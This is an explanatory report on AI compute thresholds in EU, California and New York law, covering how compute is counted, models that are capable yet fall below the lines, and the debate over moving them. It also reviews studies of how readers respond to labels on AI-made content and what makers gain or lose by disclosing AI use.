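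The choice of rule matters even more when a developer combines existing models. If it builds one large model out of ten smaller ones, each of which took 2 × 10^24 operations to train, the Commission adds up the training of all ten, which gives 2 × 10^25, above the threshold. For such models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 2 × 10^24. They reason that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They also admit that their method would let a company hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

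### When someone else continues the training

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The Commission does not want each of them to take on the duties of a developer, so it treats a company that adapts a model as a provider only if the change is significant. Its indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

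The example model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, a third of which is 8 × 10^24. If a newspaper group fine-tunes it on its archive of 10 billion tokens, the same formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^22 operations. That is 0.05% of the original compute, well below a third, so the newspaper group does not become a provider.

Suppose a company continues training the model on 8 trillion tokens of Polish, Czech and Slovak text. That takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, or 40% of the original, so the company becomes a provider. Because the original model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission. The company has to document only its own changes, but it must assess the systemic risks of the modified model.

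If both companies adjust all the parameters, *N* is the same before and after, so the one-third rule amounts to comparing token counts. The Commission chose a relative test because a fixed number would have made it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model than a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

A company that modifies a model often cannot find out how much compute the original training took. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission uses the relevant EU threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 operations, so the modifier becomes a provider if it adds more than a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A customer can therefore take on a provider's duties because the original developer did not disclose its compute. A company that added 5 × 10^24 operations to the example model would be a provider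 if it could not find or estimate the original total of 2.4 × 10^25, but not if it knew the total, because 5 × 10^24 is 21% of it.

Under the rule, a model can also exceed the threshold without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original. Under the indicative test, neither company has to notify, though the first would have had to if it had done all the training itself. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

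### The American line and its revenue tests

The US threshold began with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This list omits synthetic data generation, which the preamble to the EU AI Act includes, so developers have more room to leave that compute out.

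California then divides developers by revenue. All frontier developers must publish a report on each model that covers, for example, its intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company cannot avoid the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

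The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models made from such a model by *knowledge distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one or its output, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total.

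The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table applies the rules to invented developers.

| Model and developer | EU | New York, as first signed | California, and New York as amended |
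|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 operations; revenue $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Outside | Outside |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, costing $400 million; revenue $60 million | Presumed systemic risk | Covered | Frontier developer, without the duties for large ones |
| The same model; revenue $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Covered | Large frontier developer |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, distilled from a frontier model for $8 million; the developer's only model | General-purpose, no presumption | Frontier model, but the developer spent too little to have duties | Outside |

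Thresholds based on spending and on revenue cover different companies. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors can train a very large model before it sells anything. New York's original law would have imposed its full duties on such a laboratory, but the amended law imposes only lighter ones until the laboratory's revenue passes $500 million. This exception is strange if the duties exist to control dangerous models. It is easier to defend if lawmakers mainly wanted to spare companies that could not afford compliance, although a company that spends $400 million on one training run could presumably afford to write a safety framework.

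A cost test has its own weakness, because the price of compute falls. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That compute costs $139 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, but $97 million at $1.40 an hour. At the lower price, a model that took slightly more than 10^26 operations would have fallen outside New York's original definition.

Removing the distillation clause brings New York closer to the EU, where the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one. This makes the total easier to calculate, particularly for a company that trained its model on another company's output and does not know how much compute went into that company's model. A small model can also benefit from a very large training run without any of that run's compute counting towards its total.

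After New York's change, a company must still have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although AI Law Wiki describes the change as a shift from a compute-based to a revenue-based threshold. The compute threshold is probably easier to avoid than the revenue threshold. A company can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 and lose little, but it is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million.

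### Pressure to move or remove the lines

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly because the compute used to train leading models has been increasing four- to five-fold a year. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and two were above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The same study forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

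Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 floating-point operations, so that the Commission could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used to train leading models would also increase tenfold in about a year and a half, and the Commission would soon have to raise the threshold again. The researchers therefore proposed reviewing it twice a year.

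France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were due to cross the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but its summary lists no change to the compute thresholds.

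In the United States, federal pressure is on state AI laws as a whole. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on such laws before California enacted its own. The White House then issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and the administration has since promoted a national policy framework that could override them. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, and New York went ahead with its amendment in March 2026. If Congress overrode both states' laws without setting its own threshold, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations would no longer have duties under those laws but would still have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in the EU.

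## Capable models that fall below a compute line

A compute threshold is based on the idea that models trained with less computation are less capable. Epoch AI tested this by estimating training compute from test scores for models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. It therefore performed like a model above the EU's 10^25 line, although its training compute was below it.

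A factor of two in compute matters only for models near a line. Some techniques create much wider gaps between counted compute and capability, either because they get more capability from each counted operation or because the count excludes the operations that add capability.

### Where the extra ability comes from

Better algorithms and cleaner data let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) tracked the best scores on a public leaderboard among small models (at most 13 billion parameters). These scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Longer training may explain part of this gain, since a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough data.

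Some capable models fall well below the EU compute line. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and its main training run covered about 15 trillion tokens, so that run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If later training made up a fifth of the total, the total was about 4.2 × 10^24. The main run for Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 3 × 10^24. More accurate counting would not bring these models over the line, because their low totals are already correct.

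Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute line, depending on which compute is counted. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, describes a small "student" model that is nearly as capable as the larger "teacher" it learned from but takes fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

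Suppose a teacher model that uses 200 billion parameters per token writes 10 trillion tokens, and a student model with 50 billion parameters trains on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the writing takes 4 × 10^24 operations and the training takes 3 × 10^24. The total of 7 × 10^24 is below the EU line. If the teacher had written 20 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded half of them before training, the writing would have taken 8 × 10^24 operations and the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the line. The student's status can thus depend on how much unused text the teacher wrote, but not on how powerful the teacher became through its own training.

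The compute count includes reinforcement learning after the main run but gives it too little weight. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in the main run as afterwards. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason step by step, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods allowed a roughly tenfold cut in the main run without losing performance. A model that once needed 5 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 5 × 10^23 afterwards would then need only 5.5 × 10^24 in total, which would put it below the EU line with the same ability.

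Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, to continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations in its main training run.

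Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, though it labels the estimate low-precision. If that is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when it came out, took fewer than 10^26 operations and would not have met California's definition of a frontier model. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so they would also have fallen below the American line of 10^26.

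The drop in compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected compute to grow again once spending on reinforcement learning caught up with spending on the main run. In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days, and the Blackwell chips OpenAI used are faster than that. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably above both lines.

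### Computation at the time of use

A trained model can also do better on a task if it computes for longer, for example by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and picking the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect of this extra computation, called *inference*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

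Suppose a model's main training run, called pre-training, used 10^24 operations, and the model then gets 10,000 times the usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training count is still 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold.

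Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. Many techniques also stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute. Ord notes that laboratories were quickly raising that limit, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

The cost of extra inference depends on how many questions someone asks. By Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4, an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and pre-training covers 10 trillion. An answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes 10 million tokens, a millionth of the pre-training data. A company that serves millions of customers could not afford this for every question, but a malicious user with a few hard questions could, and regulators worry most about such cases.

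The EU and American rules don't count this computation towards their thresholds, except that the EU counts inference that produces private training data. Ord argues that simply adding inference compute would change what the threshold is for. Training compute is a property of the model, while inference compute depends on the user, so the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another.

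### Combined and adapted models

Developers can also build a capable system out of parts that are each below a compute line. Hooker points out that most products chain several models or connect a model to a search engine, documents and other tools, which adds little or no training compute. In 2024 she complained that no rule specified whether to add up the training compute of all the models in such a system. The European Commission has since decided to add it up when a developer merges several models into one. Separate models that only pass work to one another presumably keep separate totals.

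Further training by other companies rarely affects a model's status either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the main training run. Nearly all fine-tuning therefore falls far below the Commission's one-third threshold, even if it removes the original developer's safeguards.

| Source of ability | Counted towards the EU's 10^25? | What the count misses |
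|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | There are no extra operations to count | The whole gain |
| Learning from a larger model's output | Generating private training data, yes; training the larger model, no | Most of the larger model's contribution |
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | Yes | The higher return on each operation |
| More computation at the time of use | No | The whole gain |
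| Merging several models into one | Yes, the training of every part | Little |
| Search engines, documents and other tools | No | The whole gain |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Only a change above a third makes that company a provider | Nearly all fine-tuned versions |

### Forecasts of how many models would cross

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that by the end of 2026, 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 51 to 119), 24 would exceed 10^26 (12 to 38), and two would exceed 10^27 (none to five). A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. The forecasts agree fairly well, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

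Epoch AI's list of named models from mid-2025 contains 33 above 10^25. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for the end of that year was 45, so the list was roughly on course. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of 2025. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision and could not rule out that 22 other models are also above 10^25.

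The list stops in mid-2025, so it cannot show whether the forecasts for late 2026 were right, but other evidence suggests that the largest models kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows the training compute of leading language models growing fivefold a year. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations at the end of November. That fits the forecast of a couple of models above 10^27, but it is little help in estimating how many models are between 10^25 and 10^26, where smaller developers and more efficient methods matter most.

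### Hooker's objection and the first-filter defence

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can know where to set a fixed threshold. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use them. Some risks that grow with a model's size, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear in models far below both thresholds. A compute count also doesn't reflect whether a model has had safety training.

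She adds that a single compute line treats different kinds of models unequally. Covering more languages tends to require more compute, so a multilingual model may cross the line without being more capable in any one language. Biology models tend to need less compute, so a dangerous one might stay below the line.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. They argue that it should be a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safety measures their developers must take. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they carry out a full risk assessment.

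Using a compute threshold to select models for evaluation answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models. If a multilingual model above the line turns out to be harmless, its developer has paid for an evaluation but can drop unnecessary precautions. Dangerous models below the line are still missed because they never reach the evaluation stage. Heim and Koessler say that other laws partly cover such models.

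They also expected the link between compute and risk to change gradually. The new reasoning methods of 2024 cut the compute used in the main run about tenfold, which looks more like the rapid change that Hooker predicted. Their advice to count only the main run has also become less sound, because it assumed that later training would be small, usually about 1% of the main run, and such training soon became larger and more valuable.

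Even so, the filter may be partly useful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that abilities seen in leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. If new abilities generally appear first in models above the line, the filter gives regulators a few months' notice of what smaller models will be able to do, but no control over those models once they are released.

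### Avoidance and ordinary progress

Heim and Koessler do not think a developer is avoiding the rules if it needs less compute because it has found a better method. They argue that deliberate avoidance is difficult because a developer that simply trains with fewer operations gets a weaker and less risky model. This is a good argument about training runs that are cut short, but it is less convincing for distillation or extra inference, which can replace some of the lost ability with compute that is left out of the count.

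Hooker describes how a developer could deliberately avoid the lower compute line in the 2023 US executive order. That line was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so keeping such data below half of the total would leave only the general line of 10^26. Her example of a model that would escape the lower line, Galactica-120B, appeared in 2022, before the order, so it shows that the gap was real but not that anybody exploited it.

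GPT-5 is not evidence of avoidance either. Epoch AI attributes the model's lower compute to better returns from reinforcement learning, a shortage of compute for experiments and pressure to release quickly. So none of the cases here is a documented example of a developer staying below a line to avoid the duties that apply above it.

Such avoidance would be hard to detect from outside. Researchers can use company accounts to look for firms that bunch just below a threshold. Some models are just below 10^25, including Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but a company might choose that size because of its budget. Public estimates are also too rough to reveal bunching. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is within a factor of three and "speculative" if it is within a factor of 30, so estimates for a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 would fall on both sides of the line. A developer's own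 plans would be better evidence, because they might show that it had shrunk a run to avoid the duties.

### Moving the line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and add benchmarks, by *delegated act*, without going through the full legislative process. It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model now takes less compute to train, while cheaper compute is a reason to raise it, because more small companies cross it.

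Lowering the compute line would bring in many more models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 19 models above 10^24 and four above 10^25. On 30 November 2026, Sacks objected to a proposed American cut-off of 10^25, arguing that it was about 100 times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories could more easily afford.

The line could also move with the field. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year. Kumar and Manning considered a line at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and their middle forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed it through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model trained with the most compute today would fall below the line after about 17 months, though it would be just as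 capable. A relative line therefore suits a regulator that wants to watch new abilities, but not one that wants to control a fixed level of danger.

To address the problem of inference, Ord considers a two-part line. It would cover models above 10^26 operations, and also models above a smaller number, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to make good use of extra inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and less clear-cut than a single line. Most new language models can now reason at length, so the second condition might cover nearly every model above 10^24.

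### Tests and designation

Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what lawmakers care about. Hooker proposes using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research laboratory she then led, also recommends additional measures. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and Heim and Koessler warn that developers may be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making it much weaker. Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

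They also require staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models above 10^25 is about right, that is roughly two models for each member of staff, not counting models below the line.

Testing a model also gives regulators little information about how people run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training thresholds for pre-screening models, but argues that regulators also need rules that apply when models are used. It sorts possible tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each tool is.

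The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk under the AI Act even if its training took less than 10^25 floating-point operations, because that threshold only creates a presumption. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size and data, its benchmark results, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. Fenwick notes that a company that distils a model to stay below the threshold may therefore gain nothing.

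Under the Act's wording, a developer must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities but falls below the compute line. The burden of proof is on the developer above the line, but below it the developer first decides for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that it does not. If the developer decides it does not, the Commission needs other evidence to act, such as public test results or an alert from the panel.

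Designation also comes late for an open-weight model, because the Commission can place duties on the developer but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

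## What readers infer from labels on partly AI-made work

Labels on articles and pictures are meant for the public, unlike compute thresholds, which matter mainly to developers and regulators. Distinguishing generated work from assisted work helps readers only if they understand the label roughly as lawmakers intended.

### The assumption of full automation

Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, in summer 2023, about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of them from the text of the original articles. Some participants rated each headline's accuracy and the others rated how likely they were to share it, on scales from 1 to 6.

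The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw no labels. Three groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence": one on all the AI headlines, one on half of them, and one on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. The last group saw the false headlines marked as false.

The AI label lowered the ratings of AI headlines by 0.17 points on average, and the effect was about as large for true headlines as for false ones. Human-written headlines that wrongly carried the label lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. The "false" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false", but the AI label did make them doubt accurate headlines. Without labels, participants rated the AI versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The AI label lowered the accuracy ratings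 of AI headlines by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled that advantage.

The second experiment, in March 2024, tested what people thought the label meant. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain each rated ten headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw labels without an explanation, and three more groups first read a definition of "AI-generated".

| What participants read about the label | Change in ratings compared with no label |
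|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who read no definition of the label reacted almost exactly like those who had read that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. When participants explained what the label meant to them, they agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.1 on a scale of 1 to 7), but they also tended to accept first drafts and summaries written by AI as "AI-generated".

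If a newspaper put a plain "AI" label on the unchecked Spanish translation of the library report, as the EU probably requires, many readers would presumably think a machine had produced the story, although the reporter investigated and wrote it herself. The same conclusion would be much closer to the truth for the machine draft.

The ratings did not differ significantly between polishing and drafting, the distinction Amazon's rule depends on. They fell only when the definition gave the journalist no role. This dividing line is closer to the EU's exemption for text that a person has reviewed, although the experiment's definitions did not mention fact-checking. Participants also wanted labels on most uses of AI, including light ones. If lawmakers required such broad labels without an explanation, many readers would overestimate what AI had done.

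### Labels about origin and labels about deception

A label can tell viewers how someone made a picture, or it can warn them that the picture may mislead. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues compared these two kinds of label in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

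In the first experiment, of 3,223 people, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied). "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could have been due to chance. The "AI-Generated" label hardly changed people's stated willingness to share the post, while the other labels reduced it.

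The second experiment, with 4,356 people, is more relevant to the line between editing and generation. Labels described the image as "generated using artificial intelligence", as "edited or digitally altered", or as neither, with or without a warning that it could mislead people. On average, "generated" lowered belief in the claim by 0.18 standard deviations and "altered" by 0.12. They lowered the image's credibility by almost the same amount, 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The largest drop in belief, 0.34, came from combining "generated" with the warning.

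The word "edited" evidently did little to reassure viewers. Their reaction was reasonable here, because every image was fake. But the same word might also make people doubt a news photograph from which an editor had removed some dust. The experiments didn't test this, because they included no harmless pictures.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with a genuine or AI-made picture. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

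With labels, people rejected false claims that came with AI pictures 84.9% of the time, up from 82.1%. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that came with such pictures. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it described only the picture.

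AI labels don't always shift credibility in the same direction. In an experiment with 433 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label lowered the credibility of correct science posts and raised that of false ones. If people mistake a label about origin for a judgment of accuracy, more detail about the origin won't necessarily correct them.

### What people conclude from a missing label

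Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. If viewers believe that a platform labels everything AI has made, they take a missing label to mean that AI did not make the content. Researchers first found this with fact-checking warnings and named it the *implied truth effect*. When only some false stories carried a warning, people found the others more credible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect remains even after participants hear how the labelling works. This matters for any rule with a labelling threshold, because work just below the threshold goes unlabelled.

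Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect for AI labels. Participants who saw labels on some posts became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Even an AI labeling system that worked perfectly would not label these posts, because the deception was in the caption.

Altay and Gilardi tested headlines for the same effect and did not find it, even in the group where half of the AI headlines lacked a label. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points when other headlines carried labels, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The upper end of the interval is about as large as the label's own effect, so a small gain is still possible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may also differ from text. The evidence is divided, and neither experiment included pictures or texts that AI had only partly edited.

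Incomplete labelling could also make people suspicious of unlabelled work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most social media feeds now mix human and AI content.

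### The cost of disclosing

Readers are poor at noticing AI editing without a label. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people four unlabelled posts each, one written by a person and three that AI had refined. The refinements did not detectably change how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed. Participants correctly judged whether AI had altered a post only 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume a person had written it. Even when the researchers told the AI to add an idea that was not in the original, readers rated the result as more trustworthy.

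A writer who has AI polish a post and doesn't disclose it therefore seems to lose nothing, but one who discloses it often loses readers' trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that trust fell because participants saw the work as less legitimate, and that it fell whether or not they already suspected AI use. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. For academic work, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a 0.32-point fall in the perceived quality of manuscripts on a five-point scale.

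The penalty does not appear in every study. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people short stories with a human label, an AI label or no author line, and found no reliable difference in how enjoyable or creative they found the stories. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which an AI label did not make policy messages less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label.

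But readers can think less of the author without thinking less of the text. Todasco and Cesare's participants guessed that the stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which disclosure did not affect trust in the text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. The creator usually decides whether to disclose.

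*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists considerations for and against disclosure, including the chance that readers will notice, the penalty for a false claim, the expected stigma and how often others disclose. In the simplest version of the decision, a writer does better not to disclose when *q* × *X* is less than *D*, where *q* is the chance of exposure, *X* the loss from exposure and *D* the loss from disclosing.

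Suppose a news site loses €300 in subscriptions whenever it labels an article as partly AI-made, and would lose €5,000 if someone exposed an unlabelled one. At a 4% chance of exposure, leaving the article unlabelled costs €200 on average, so the site doesn't label it. It would label the article only if the chance rose above 6%.

The €300 loss adds to the notch because it starts at the same point as the duty to label. In the EU, human review removes that duty, so a publisher has an incentive to do a proper check if it costs less than €300, or just to claim to have done one.

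*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues, but does not test, that the incentive to under-report is strongest for the work that matters most, because its authors have the most reputation to lose. Low declaration rates in academic journals are consistent with this argument but could have other causes. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a "ghostwriter effect", in which people mentally push AI's contribution into the background and so understate it without meaning to deceive.

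In Fourie's raw data from economics, sole authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. This also complicates the idea that authors hide AI use to protect their reputations, because a sole author might be expected to disclose least, since readers would know who had used it. The data come mostly from about four series of papers, though, and the comparison cannot separate willingness to disclose from actual AI use. None of these studies found evidence of a maker cutting back on AI to stay below a labelling line.

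### Whether finer labels would help

If readers take a single label to mean full automation, the obvious remedy is a label that states what AI did. The EU's optional "generated" and "modified" icons partly do this. The best evidence for such labels comes from Altay and Gilardi's experiment, in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned from a definition that a journalist had been involved. But participants read the definition twice and answered a question about it, while someone scrolling through the news sees only an icon.

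Even a short label can convey who did most of the work. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants tended to describe comments marked "human with AI assistance" as written by a person and polished by AI. They more often saw "AI with human assistance" as written by AI under human supervision. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers of scientific papers made similar distinctions. None penalised papers that disclosed AI assistance, some penalised papers whose experiments an AI agent had run under the authors' review, and all penalised papers done entirely by AI.

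Percentage labels are less promising. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to rate each text's author before and after being told how much AI had contributed. The stated share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the sentences attributed to AI were highlighted. AI had actually written all the texts, so only the disclosure varied.

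As the stated AI share rose, readers rated the author as less trustworthy, warm, competent and likable. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings, so they could not have detected a point where assistance became authorship. Readers' comments suggest a gradual change. 125 of the 183 comments that called the AI use appropriate were about texts with a stated share below 50%, and 77 of the 103 that complained about a lack of effort were about texts at 50% or above.

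Readers also interpreted the same share of AI involvement differently depending on the text. One reader did not mind that AI had contributed 10% of a guide to industrial equipment, but another doubted the sincerity of an apology letter with the same share. Both wanted to know whether the author had done the part that mattered, and a percentage alone would not have shown that.

Longer explanations can supply that information, but they may reduce trust more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 34 people read news articles with light or heavy AI involvement. Everyone first read articles without a disclosure. Then one group saw a single line about AI's role, and the other saw a paragraph that listed AI's tasks, confirmed human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

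| Disclosure | Would subscribe, light AI use | Would subscribe, heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (light and heavy together) | 50% (light and heavy together) |
| One line | 50% | 38% |
| Detailed | 33% | 22% |

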